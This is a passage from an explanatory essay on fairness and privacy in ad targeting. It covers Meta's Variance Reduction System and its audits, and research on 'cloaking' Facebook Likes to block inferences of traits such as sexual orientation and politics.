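The system takes gender from users' profiles. Meta's database doesn't record race, so the system estimates it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines US census figures for surnames and ZIP codes. For example, if half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a certain ZIP code, then someone with that surname in that ZIP code has an estimated 80% chance of being Black. Meta counts a person as belonging to a group if the estimate is above 50%. The 2022 system uses ZIP codes because they reveal so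 much about race, which is presumably why the 2019 settlement had barred the audience tool from using them.

The system corrects a skewed ad by changing its bids. Meta's engineers describe the method in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). An ad's total in an auction is the advertiser's bid plus a quality score, and the system multiplies the bid by a number above or below 1. Raising the bid moves the ad to the top of the auction about 40% of the time, and lowering it moves the ad to the bottom about 85% of the time.

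A neural network called the controller determines which bids to raise. Its inputs are the direction of the ad's current imbalance, such as "women are getting too few impressions", and an embedding of the platform activity of the person about to see the ad. The controller does not receive that person's gender or estimated race, and the embedding is made without any field that states or derives from either trait.

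The controller learns how to use the embedding from group totals. Meta runs simulated auctions and scores each batch of impressions as the number that went to the under-served group minus the number that went to the over-served group, plus random noise for privacy. If women are under-served and receive seven of the ten impressions in a batch, the score is 7 − 3, or +4, before the noise is added. The controller doesn't receive any individual's gender, but over many batches it can learn which kinds of embedding go with high scores, and those embeddings belong mostly to women.

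So the controller learns to infer gender from behaviour, and a second controller does the same for estimated race. The VRS relies on the same weakness that made Special Ad Audiences fail, which is that behavioural data reveals these traits. If the embeddings held no trace of gender or race, the controllers could not determine whose bids to raise. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly argues that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if Meta had used the traits directly.

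### What the system achieved

In a two-week experiment on Meta's platforms, Timmaraju and colleagues found that the system reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and 54% for estimated race. The Justice Department and Meta then agreed targets for the share of ads that had to stay within certain limits. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reports that Meta met all of them from May to August 2024. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

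| Trait and limit on variance | Ads required to meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse is a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, with the department's consent. Its results matched Meta's exactly, but it calculated them from totals that Meta had supplied, so the match mostly shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly.

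Independent researchers tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025). They ran 36 pairs of identical ads at $20 per ad, and switched the system on for one ad in each pair by labelling it as a housing ad. The ads were for things like golf, a hair product and universities, because running a real housing ad without the label would have broken Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

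The test was partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that had the system switched on, and those ads will tend to lie close to their own average. But the estimate is probably about right. The estimated Black share was 42%, close to the 43% the researchers found when they separately checked how many of their uploaded voters Facebook had matched to accounts.

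With the system on, however, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of the six pairs that used the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. The researchers call this levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group loses, without the other group gaining.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it seemed to have much less effect. Without the system, 60–65% of the people who saw the hair product ad were Black. Labelling the ad as a housing ad reduced that share to 43–44%, but labelling it as a job or credit ad reduced the share only to 55–60%.

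Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the targets. Because the system counts impressions and not people, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would give a variance of zero. Because an ad with few impressions counts as much as one with many, Meta could also meet the race target while ignoring the 19% of ads with the most impressions, though the researchers had no evidence that it does. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, used as a stand-in for housing ads, that 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions.

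A much simpler method did better in their tests. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than a single campaign with the VRS. But it requires someone to sort every person by race and gender beforehand, which Meta took elaborate steps to avoid in its design.

### The settlement's end date

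The settlement probably no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or let a reviewer check them. In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice told the court, on behalf of both sides, that the settlement would run until 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension or said whether the VRS is still running. Expiry also ends the department's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations, although the department still can't revive claims it already had in June 2022. Meta may have kept the system anyway, since the Fair Housing Act still applies and the settlement left unresolved whether Meta's ad delivery had violated it.

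### Why correcting a disparity requires the trait

Calculating the variance for race requires at least an estimate of how many people in each racial group saw the ad, so it depends on information about users' groups, as Timmaraju and colleagues say. The outside audits needed this information too, and could measure race only because North Carolina records each voter's race and publishes it. A company that deletes all information about race from its systems can still discriminate by race, and will find the discrimination much harder to notice.

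The privacy objection is that this measurement creates the inference many people want to prevent. A company that can estimate the race of all its users might later find other uses for the estimates, or have to hand them over. In the EU, the special-category rules for inferred traits would also cover these estimates. To address the objection, Meta uses estimated race only in group totals and adds random noise to those totals. Without noise, someone who knew the estimates for all but one person in a batch could work out the last one by subtraction. The noise hides any one person's estimate but has little effect on totals over thousands of impressions.

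Imana and colleagues doubt that the noise is worth having. They point out that the estimation method is public, so anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can make the same estimate. The noise also makes the system harder to audit, because Meta can blame it for any discrepancy that an outsider finds. Their argument is good for race but weaker for gender, which Meta takes from profiles that may not be public.

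The noise may keep the training totals private, but it also doesn't stop people from using the controllers trained on them to infer traits. Someone inside Meta could, in principle, give the gender controller a person's embedding, with an input indicating that women are under-served, and see whether it raises the bid. If it does, the person is probably a woman.

Estimating people's race instead of asking them introduces errors that hide part of the disparity. Suppose the eligible audience is half Black and half white, and 65% of an ad's impressions go to white people. The true variance is 15%. If the method misclassifies one person in five in each group, it will count 59% of the impressions as going to white people (80% of 65, plus 20% of 35). The measured variance is then 9%, so the ad falls within the 10% limit. More accurate data on race would fix this, but Meta would then know more about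 each user.

One proposal from Imana and colleagues is for Meta to let people turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. This would partly avoid the conflict, because it would remove the skew those predictions cause for people who opt out, without anyone having to estimate their race. Skew from competition between advertisers would remain, and Meta would still need to know or estimate race to measure it.

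## The cloaking device for Facebook Likes

In the cases so far, Meta decided which categories to delete and which ads to rebalance. Chen and colleagues proposed a tool that would leave the choice to the user. When a model infers a trait from a person's Likes, the platform would show that person the smallest set of Likes that would have to be removed to prevent the inference. The person could then withhold those Likes from the model with what the researchers call a "cloaking device". Cloaked Likes would stay on the profile, where friends could still see them.

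Chen and colleagues give the example of Manu, whom a model has classified as gay from his Likes. He may be gay and not want advertisers to know, or straight and want to correct a mistake. Goethals and colleagues explain that letting him forbid the inference itself would not protect him from closely related inferences later. If Facebook agreed not to estimate his sexual orientation, it could still estimate how likely he is to click on an ad for a gay dating app, whereas hiding the Likes weakens both estimates.

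### Explanations for blocked web pages

The method comes from *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014), which addressed a different problem. Companies don't want their ads to appear on pornographic pages, so advertising firms use classifiers that judge each page by its words. When a classifier blocks a page, customers and managers may want to know why. The paper defines an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the classification, when removing only some of them would not. For one page that a model had classified as adult content, the explanation was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" is in the set.

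Researchers now call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes what the model would have done with a different input. Each explanation applies to only one case. Martens and Provost also tested whether a general list of the model's most heavily weighted words could explain its decisions, and found that it took more than 2,000 words to explain even half of the pages. If Facebook profiles vary as much as web pages do, a platform-wide list of sensitive interests, like the one Meta deleted, will miss much of what reveals a particular user's private traits.

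### How the device chooses which Likes to hide

The device works on the linear score described earlier, with the cutoff set to target the top 10% of users. It hides the user's most heavily weighted Like and subtracts its weight from the score, then repeats this with the next heaviest until the score no longer exceeds the cutoff.

Suppose a user has five Likes with weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the cutoff is 1.0. Her score is 2.3, so the advertiser targets her. Hiding the first Like lowers the score to 1.4, which is still above the cutoff. Hiding the second as well lowers it to 0.7, so she has to hide two Likes.

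The procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the biggest gain at each step without planning ahead. Greedy procedures often miss the best solution, but Martens and Provost proved that this one always finds a smallest possible set when the score is a simple sum. Hiding the heaviest Likes lowers the score at least as much as hiding any other set of the same size. If hiding the two heaviest is not enough, for example, hiding any other two won't be either. This avoids a huge search, since a user with 200 Likes has more than two trillion possible sets of seven.

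In more complicated models, the effect of one Like can depend on which others are present. Martens and Provost's method for these models first removes each Like alone, then keeps extending whichever combination of removals has lowered the score the most. It may miss a smaller set that would also work.

Chen and colleagues measure how hard a trait is to cloak by averaging over everyone the advertiser targets:

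effort = total number of Likes that targeted users must hide ÷ number of targeted users

This treats all Likes as equally easy to give up, but some may be harder to give up than others. If the user in the example refused to hide the Like worth 0.9, she could still get below the cutoff by hiding the other four, but that would double her effort.

### How many Likes people had to hide

The researchers tested the device on 164,883 US users of myPersonality, the Facebook application that also supplied Kosinski and colleagues' data. They used Kosinski and colleagues' method for 23 prediction tasks, covering traits such as gender, religion, intelligence and drug use. They then converted the results back into one weight per Like to calculate the effect of hiding each Like.

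| Prediction | Likes to hide, all targeted users | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted | All targeted users, if the platform uses naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 15.5 |
| Gay (men) | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| Democrat | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 65.4 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Single | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 101.7 |
| Mean of all 23 tasks | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

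On average, targeted users had to hide 7.5 Likes. For most traits this was roughly 2–4% of their profile, but it was nearly 10% for being Muslim and 8% for being 37 or older. Individuals varied a lot. Chen and colleagues plot the results for two men whom the model rated as likely to be gay. Hiding fewer than ten Likes sharply lowered the estimate for one but hardly changed it for the other.

People with the trait usually had to hide more Likes than people whom the model had flagged by mistake. The gap was widest for religion, where Muslims had to hide 28 Likes and wrongly flagged non-Muslims had to hide three. One reason is that wrongly flagged people often score just above the cutoff. The pattern was reversed for a few tasks, such as predicting high IQ, but the device generally works better for correcting wrong predictions than for hiding traits people really have.

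The overall averages obscure this for rare traits. Judging from the figures for gay men, only about a third of the men in the targeted group were gay, so the average of 5.7 mostly reflects straight men. Gay men had to hide nearly 11 Likes, or 7% of their profile.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much harder cloaking is because each person's Likes are correlated. They replaced each user's Likes with the same number drawn at random, favoring popular pages. In this shuffled data, users had to hide fewer than two Likes on average for all but three of the traits. Real profiles were several times harder to cloak, because someone with one revealing Like tends to have others.

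### What happens if the platform changes its model

The average effort rises from 7.5 Likes to 50.6 if the platform switches to naive Bayes, which double-counts Likes that go together (last column of the table).

Suppose a user has two unrelated Likes with weights of 1.0 and 0.8, and also likes ten pages about one singer, which fans always like together. Together, the ten pages are worth 1.0. A regression accounts for the overlap and gives each page a weight of 0.1, for a total score of 2.8. If the cutoff is 1.5, hiding the two unrelated Likes is enough. Naive Bayes scores each page separately, so each gets the full 1.0 and the total is 11.8. The cutoff rises too, because the model inflates other users' scores in the same way. But even if it rises to 4.0, the user has to hide eight Likes.

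The mean of 50.6 somewhat overstates the problem for a typical trait. Gender alone accounts for a good part of it, and the median across the 23 tasks is about 25. Naive Bayes also tends to pick out people with very long profiles, because it can count each additional Like in full. In an earlier version of the study, where the mean was 57, Chen and colleagues report that people the model classified as female had to hide 377 Likes, or about 26% of their profile. That suggests their profiles had well over a thousand Likes, while the average user in the task had 209. Across all traits, the share of their profile users had to hide rose from 3% to 15%.

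A platform that made this switch would also lose accuracy. Chen and colleagues put the average loss, excluding gender, at only 5%. But the AUCs they list for the other 22 tasks fall from an average of 0.72 to 0.65, a loss of almost a third of the model's advantage over guessing. For gender, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.67. Few advertisers would accept that loss just to thwart people who hide their Likes.

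A platform may be able to make cloaking harder without losing accuracy, though. When the researchers fitted a regression directly to the Likes, without first reducing them to 100 numbers, the AUC for gay men rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90, and the average number of Likes to hide rose from 5.7 to 9.1. So an engineer who only wanted better predictions could make cloaking harder by accident. Chen and colleagues also expect that some firms would deliberately offer only "the semblance of transparency and control".

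Retraining could weaken the device further. The study assumes a fixed attacker, meaning that the platform either rarely updates its model or keeps training it on cloaked Likes and ignores them only when scoring the person who hid them. In the singer example, hiding nine of the ten pages lowers their combined contribution to the regression score from 1.0 to 0.1. But if many fans hid the same nine pages and the platform retrained its model without those Likes, the tenth page would take on most of the weight.

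### What stays exposed

A model can still infer a trait after someone falls below the cutoff. The averages for gender imply that about 99% of the people in the top tenth were women. If a woman hides ten Likes and drops just below that group, the model's prediction that she is a woman is still almost certain, and an advertiser who targeted the top 20% would reach her anyway. Dropping below the cutoff hides a rare trait better, because most people near the cutoff don't have the trait. But a gay man who drops just below it still ranks above nearly 90% of men.

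The cutoff can also move. Chen and colleagues considered one user at a time, but they note that if the advertiser always targets the top tenth, someone else replaces each person who leaves. If everyone in the top tenth used the device, the cutoff would fall, and some of them would be above it again.

Facebook would still have the cloaked Likes, and so would anyone who had copied them. A second company could feed the same Likes into its own model and ignore the user's choice. The list of cloaked Likes might even be more sensitive than the profile, since the device picks out the strongest evidence for the trait. Straight men whom the model had wrongly flagged as gay would have such lists too, so having one wouldn't prove that a man is gay, but the straight men's lists would usually be shorter.

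The platform also has to reveal its inference and the Likes behind it. An ad delivery model trained on clicks has no such inference to reveal, because it produces no score for a trait such as being gay. Facebook could build a separate model to warn people about the inference, but it would then be estimating everyone's sexual orientation to protect it. It might be better to apply the device to the ad itself and show which Likes the user would have had to hide to avoid seeing it. This doesn't require naming the trait, because the method works for any score.

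The study counts the Likes that users give up but doesn't measure how much worse their ads or recommendations become. It also tests each trait separately and at only one point in time. Goethals and colleagues found that the protection wears off as people add new Likes.

### The controls that platforms offer

In 2014, Facebook added an explanation called "Why am I seeing this ad?" and let people edit the interests that advertisers could use to target them. Chen and colleagues saw this as support for their approach, although neither change let users choose which Likes a model could use to infer a trait.

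Facebook's settings let users stop advertisers from targeting them by details such as their employer or relationship status. But according to *Performing Platform Governance*, Facebook warned in the fine print that this choice "does not affect whether we can use this same profile information" to put them in other categories or personalise their ads in other ways. A cloaked Like, by contrast, is supposed to be unavailable for any inference.

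Deleting history is closer to cloaking. *Users' Activity Logs* (Alashwali, 2026) describes how Google lets people delete individual searches and videos, or have everything deleted automatically after a set time. In 2021, Google saved activity by default, keeping web activity for 18 months and YouTube activity for 36. But automatic deletion removes entries by age, not by what they reveal. Someone who watches videos about a new diagnosis may have to wait three years for the entries to disappear unless they delete them by hand, and Google doesn't tell them which entries are revealing.

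Deletion also prevents users from using their own history. Alashwali analysed interviews with 30 Google account holders in Saudi Arabia, some of whom valued their history because it helped them find pages and videos again. One said of YouTube, "I would never turn on the auto-delete". With a cloaking device, such users could keep their history and withhold it only from the model.

### Early audits of Google and YouTube

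Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) ran an early test of such controls in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*. They built a program that simulated thousands of web users and used it to study Google's Ad Settings page, which listed the interests Google had inferred about a person and let them remove any they didn't want.

In one experiment, 500 simulated users visited websites about substance abuse. Their Ad Settings pages listed no interests afterwards, yet 16% of the ads they saw were for one rehabilitation centre. A comparison group that had not visited the websites saw none of these ads. Datta and colleagues suspected remarketing, where a company advertises to people who have already visited its website. In another experiment, all the simulated users visited dating websites, and half then removed the interest in dating from their settings. That half saw 34 ads with dating keywords,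 compared with 109 for the others. A similar test for weight loss found no significant difference. Removing a listed interest could therefore reduce related ads, but users had no way to remove a sensitive signal that the page didn't list.

Later audits of YouTube's controls produced conflicting results about how well they work. For Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), 22,722 volunteers shared data about their recommendations and installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly chose which of YouTube's own controls the button would press (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*). Mozilla concluded that the controls had little effect and that most unwanted videos still got through. Engadget reported the figures for each control.

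Liu and colleagues used simulated users instead. Each watched 40 videos on one topic, such as left-wing or right-wing politics, and then repeated a single action 40 times to get rid of the topic. The researchers compared the top ten recommendations on the homepage before and after.

| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented for Mozilla's volunteers | Drop in homepage recommendations on the topic for Liu and colleagues' simulated users |
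|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |

The results for "Not interested" probably differ because the button was used differently. The simulated users pressed it up to 40 times on one topic and watched nothing else while doing so. The volunteers pressed it on all sorts of videos while using YouTube normally, and may have watched more of what they had just rejected. The simulated result shows what a very persistent user might achieve, and the volunteers' result is closer to what most people can expect.

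Deleting history is the control in the table that most resembles cloaking. Forty deletions should have removed nearly everything the simulated users had watched. Recommendations of left-wing political videos fell from 30% to zero, but those of videos critical of religion fell only from 32% to 24%, which was not a significant change. Each percentage is based on just 50 recommendations, so the difference between topics may be partly chance. None of the controls significantly changed the recommendations shown beside a video while it plays.

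Both audits measured what users see, not what YouTube can infer about them. Someone who presses "Not interested" 40 times to remove right-wing videos from the homepage also gives YouTube evidence of their politics. Deletion removes evidence instead, but neither audit tested whether a model could still guess the trait afterwards.

### Meta's "See less" control

Meta lets users choose to "See less" of an ad topic and says advertisers then can't target them based on an interest in that topic. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested this control with 201 Facebook users. Some had young children and others had been on a diet. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to choose "See less" for parenting or body weight control, and collected every participant's ads in three rounds about a week apart. They asked participants who weren't seeing any ads on their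 topic to visit relevant advertisers' websites.

| Topic and group | Share of ads on the topic before | Share in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, chose "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight control, chose "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight control, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The shares account for how closely each ad matched the topic. In both cases, people who used the control did better than those who did not, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study collected at most 22 ads from each person, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the results make it unlikely that "See less" works as well as many users would expect, since people who asked for fewer ads about body weight ended up with about three times the share they had before.

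The control seemed to work least well for people who fitted the inference. Among those who chose to see less about parenting, the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5% to 18.3% for women aged 25 to 45, and fell from 18.7% to 4.1% for everyone else. After correction for multiple tests, this difference was significant only at a loose threshold. But it resembles the pattern in the Likes study, where people with the trait had to hide more Likes. Blocking one signal has little effect if many others support the same inference.

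Castleman and Korolova suspect that the control fails because it works on interest categories, while Meta increasingly lets its AI system find an audience without them. They could not see which ads used that system, but the explanations attached to the ads fit this account. Among ads for local businesses and services, 67% came with only generic reasons, such as the user being an adult in the United States. These reasons may accurately describe what the advertiser selected, but they don't help someone who wants to stop the ads. A counterfactual explanation would name the Likes or website visits without which the user would not have seen the ad.

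### Awareness and official audits

People also can't use a control they don't know about. In Liu and colleagues' survey of US adults, 44% of YouTube users had not known that "Not interested" existed, and about half had not known that they could delete videos from their history. Alashwali cites an earlier study in which only 36% of participants had visited the page where Google shows people their saved activity. Some of the people Alashwali studied confused that record with their browser history, so they could have cleared one and believed they had cleared both. A cloaking device would probably have the same problem, because people would have to look up an inference, read a list and decide what to hide.

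The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to pay for independent audits, which cover the options users have for changing their recommendations. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises the results. For YouTube, the accounting firm EY compared recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options had an influence. The audit reports for Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although people use the two platforms differently. Checks at a single point in time also don't establish whether users understand the options or notice any change. Google's Ad Settings page passed a test like EY's for dating ads in 2014, but the page showed nothing to simulated users who had visited websites about substance abuse.

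## Cloaking groups of related Likes so that protection lasts

Chen and colleagues' proposed device finds the fewest Likes a person must hide to fall below an advertiser's current cutoff. But the person will later like something else, probably of the same kind, and the platform can use that Like too. In *The trade-offs of obscuring your digital footprints* (2023), Goethals, Matz and colleagues asked whether cloaking whole groups of related Likes would keep people hidden for longer, and how it would affect predictions that they want a platform to make. In the full study, published in *Big Data* in 2025, Goethals and colleagues tested both on the myPersonality data for six inferences: male, female, gay, lesbian, Democrat and Republican.

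### Sorting the pages into 50 groups

The researchers call their groups "metafeatures". The idea comes from *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020), which uses short rules to describe how a complicated model makes its decisions. A rule about a single page applies to very few people. For example, "Curly Fries" may be among the best predictors of high intelligence, but most people whom a model rates as highly intelligent have never liked that page. A rule about a group of similar pages applies to many more of them. In the paper's tests on nine data sets, rules about groups matched a model's decisions better than rules about single items.

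Goethals and colleagues form the groups with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Like the factorisation of the Netflix ratings, NMF gives each user and each page a set of numbers. Here there are 50, one for each group, and a page's numbers show how strongly it belongs to each group. Unlike Joe's numbers, one of which was −0.5, these can't be negative. One group therefore can't cancel out another, so each has to account for a set of Likes that tend to occur together. This makes the groups fairly easy to interpret from their most heavily weighted pages, which include "Being Conservative", "Sarah Palin", "Fox News" and "Mitt Romney" in one group, and "The Bible", "Jesus Daily" and several Christian rock bands in another.

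A page can have weight in many groups, but the researchers assign it only to the group where its weight is highest. For example, a page with a weight of 0.3 in the conservative group and 0.6 in the Christian group goes into the Christian group. A user who hides only the conservative group therefore leaves the page visible, even though it is also a sign of conservative politics.

The study covers 115,326 pages, so each of the 50 groups has about 2,300 on average. NMF forms the groups without using anyone's gender, politics or sexual orientation, so the same groups can be used for every trait.

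Group cloaking starts with the same smallest set of Likes as Chen and colleagues' device. It then hides all the user's other Likes in the same groups. The platform ignores any Likes the user later adds in those groups. The pages stay on the user's profile, as with single-Like cloaking.

### John's Likes

Goethals and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user they call John, whom a model has flagged as a Republican. He may want to keep his politics private, have changed his mind, or find the political ads annoying. The model flags people with scores in about the top 5%, which at this point means above 0.148. John has 88 Likes and a score of 0.161.

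The device selects "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A", a fast-food chain, for John to hide, which lowers his score to 0.140. The first page is in the conservative group and the second is in the Christian group. Hiding both groups removes another 14 Likes, including those for Lila Rose, an anti-abortion activist, and Tim Hawkins, a Christian comedian. His score then falls to 0.120.

John then likes 87 more pages, including "Sarah Palin", "Tea Party Patriots" and "Pro-Life Rocks". Other users also add Likes, so the cutoff for the top 5% rises to 0.194.

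| What John hides | Score with 88 Likes | Likes left | Score with 175 Likes | Likes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.161 | 88 | 0.260 | 175 |
| Two single Likes | 0.140 | 86 | 0.225 | 173 |
| Two groups | 0.120 | 72 | 0.126 | 149 |
| Cutoff | 0.148 | | 0.194 | |

Hiding the two single Likes still lowers his score by 0.035, but the new Likes have raised it by much more than that, so the model flags him again. With group cloaking, the 87 new Likes raise his score by only 0.006, because the platform ignores ten of them and those ten are presumably the most revealing. (The paper also mentions 29 newly hidden pages, which doesn't fit the totals in the table.)

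Even with both groups hidden, John's score of 0.126 is still slightly higher than the share of Republicans in the data, which was about 10% of the users with known politics. The model's scores are meant as probabilities, so although he has avoided the ads, anyone who could see his score would have a little evidence about his politics.

### How long the protection lasts

The Likes in the data have no dates, so the researchers had to simulate the passage of time. They removed a random half of each user's Likes, trained the models on two thirds of the users, and cloaked everyone the models flagged in the remaining third. They then gradually put the missing Likes back and checked who was still below the cutoff. They counted only people whom the model would have flagged at both the start and the end without cloaking. This excludes people who would have dropped out of the target group anyway, who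 would have made cloaking look more effective than it was.

Cloaking single Likes did not protect users from the inference "male" for long. After users had added 10% more Likes, only 57.6% were still protected. Once their Likes had doubled, 21.5% were still protected, compared with 86.6% under group cloaking. The pattern was similar for "female", "Democrat" and "Republican". Among people flagged as Republicans who had hidden only single Likes, more than 80% were later flagged again.

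One reason is that the device hides as little as possible. It leaves people just below the cutoff, as it did with John, so a few new Likes can push them back over it. A person flagged as male had to hide eight Likes on average, while a typical man in the data had 87. His remaining Likes still suggest that he is male, and so do most of his new ones.

Single-Like cloaking lasted longer for sexual orientation, especially for "lesbian", where group cloaking had a smaller advantage. Goethals and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer of the women flagged as lesbian actually were. Their figures support this. The model flagged 7.9% of the women it was tested on, but only about 2.7% of the women in the data were lesbian, so at least two thirds of those flagged must have been straight. A straight woman flagged because of a couple of unusual Likes is unlikely to keep adding similar ones.

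The researchers also compared correctly and wrongly flagged people. With single-Like cloaking, people who really had the trait lost their protection sooner than those who didn't. With group cloaking, the difference almost disappeared. This is probably the strongest argument for hiding groups, since Chen and colleagues' device works best for people who were wrongly flagged, while a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality needs a method that works when the inference is correct.

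For a very small number of women flagged as lesbian, hiding groups worked worse than hiding single Likes, even before they added new Likes. This is probably because a group can also contain evidence against the trait. Suppose a woman's score is 1.2 and the cutoff is 1.0. Hiding a Like with a weight of 0.4 lowers her score to 0.8. If she also likes a page in the same group with a weight of −0.5, hiding the whole group raises her score to 1.3, higher than where it started. A platform could avoid this by checking the score after hiding a group and leaving pages with negative weights visible, but it would have to repeat the check whenever she liked something new.

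### Facebook's categories and a wider margin

Forming groups with NMF takes some work, and Facebook already sorts pages into categories such as "Public Figure" and "Musician/Band". Goethals and colleagues tried hiding these categories instead. This protected people less well over time than hiding NMF groups, and it hid more pages on average. The categories are both too broad and too narrow. "Public Figure" could include both Sarah Palin and a footballer, so hiding it removes many Likes that have nothing to do with politics. It would also leave a conservative television channel visible if Facebook had put it in a different category.

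Facebook's categories do have the advantage of names, so a user can understand what it means to hide "Musician/Band". An NMF group is a list of pages that someone has to read and label, and some groups may be harder to label than the two in John's example. Ramon and colleagues wanted their groups to make sense to people, but did not measure whether they did, because that would have required experiments with users. A cloaking tool would need such experiments, because John might agree to hide a Like for "Chick-fil-A" without realising that he was also hiding his favourite bands.

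The other alternative kept single-Like cloaking but added a safety margin. Users hid enough Likes to drop out of the top 10%, while the advertiser still targeted only the top 5%. This protected them better at first, but it too wore off quickly as they added Likes. The margin allows for only a limited amount of new evidence, so someone who keeps liking revealing pages will eventually use it up. Hiding a group of related Likes keeps much of that evidence from reaching the model.

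### What users give up

The simplest measure of how much data cloaking removes is the share of a user's Likes that the platform can no longer use. John hides 2 of his 175 Likes, or about 1%, with single-Like cloaking and 26, or 15%, with group cloaking. Across all six inferences, hiding groups removed substantially more Likes and gave substantially more protection. Hiding every Like would give complete protection from these models but leave no personalisation, so it matters how much useful information is lost when groups are hidden.

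To estimate this, the researchers tested how well a model could still predict the "Big Five" personality traits (Openness, Conscientiousness, Extraversion, Agreeableness and Neuroticism), which stand in for predictions that a user might want. Someone might not want a platform to infer their sexual orientation, for instance, but might welcome suggestions that suit their openness to new experiences, and the same Like can be evidence for both. For the people each model had flagged, the researchers compared predicted personality scores with questionnaire results when nothing was hidden, when single Likes were hidden and when groups of Likes were hidden.

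Hiding groups of Likes reduced the accuracy of the personality predictions more, on average, than hiding single Likes. With both methods, the loss was largest for people hiding their gender, followed by those hiding their politics. The loss looked fairly small in most cases, but Goethals and colleagues caution that "we cannot truly judge the losses in value" from a study like theirs.

This caution is justified because predictions of personality are weak to begin with, so a drop that looks trivial on a chart can be a sizable relative loss. If hiding a group lowered a correlation from 0.35 to 0.33, the share of the variation between people that the model explains would fall from 12.3% to 10.9%, a reduction of about a ninth.

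Personality is also a very indirect measure of recommendation quality. If John hides the Christian group, a model may still estimate his Extraversion almost as well from his other Likes. But a music recommender that has to ignore the same group would have no evidence of his interest in Christian rock, and might never suggest a concert he would have loved. An average over five personality traits can't show a loss that is concentrated in one part of a person's taste. A better test would hide the groups from an actual recommender and check whether it still finds the pages people later like, both inside and outside those groups. The researchers could have run a simple version of this test on the same data.

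Some users, however, would welcome this loss. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy, said it had used personality predictions from Facebook data to target voters in the 2016 US presidential election. A user who dislikes that idea would be glad that hiding their politics also makes their personality harder to predict. The researchers acknowledge that people may consider the Big Five private too, but say they chose these traits for being broad and well studied.

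### A future made from past Likes

The simulation assumes that people's future Likes are drawn at random from the same tastes as their past ones. This assumption may be reasonable over a few months, but it affects both methods, and not always in the same direction.

Single-Like cloaking might last longer in practice than it did in the simulation. One reason the researchers give for John wanting to hide is that he may no longer be a Republican. If so, he would probably stop liking Republican pages, and hiding the two Likes might protect him for years. The simulation can't reflect such a change, because his "future" Likes include ones he actually made before or at the same time as his "current" ones. People might also become more careful once a tool had shown them which Likes gave them away.

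Group cloaking might not last as long in practice as it did in the simulation. The simulated users only go on to like pages that are among the study's 115,326 and already have a group, but on a real platform new pages appear all the time. When a new politician starts a page, NMF can't assign it to a group until enough people have liked it, and in the meantime it may be very revealing. (The study leaves out pages with fewer than ten Likes.) The platform would have to update the groups regularly. Some old pages might then move to a different group, and a Like that John had hidden could become visible again.

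Real Likes also tend to come in bursts. Someone might like 20 political pages in the month before an election and none for the next three years. A random split puts about ten of these before the cloaking and ten after it, so the user's interest in politics looks steady. With real dates, all 20 might come before the cloaking, and hiding a few could then protect the user for a long time. They might instead all come after it and undo the protection within weeks.

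Without dates, it is also impossible to convert the results into months or years. The 21.5% applies to people whose records have doubled, which might take a new user a few weeks and a long-time user a decade.

Goethals's doctoral thesis, *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society* (2024), includes a revised version of the study and still lists a test on dated records as future work. None appears to have been published since. Such a test would not necessarily require Facebook data, because many standard film-rating datasets include the time of each rating. A researcher could form groups from the ratings up to a certain date, cloak users on that date and then see what their later ratings reveal.

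### If the platform adapts

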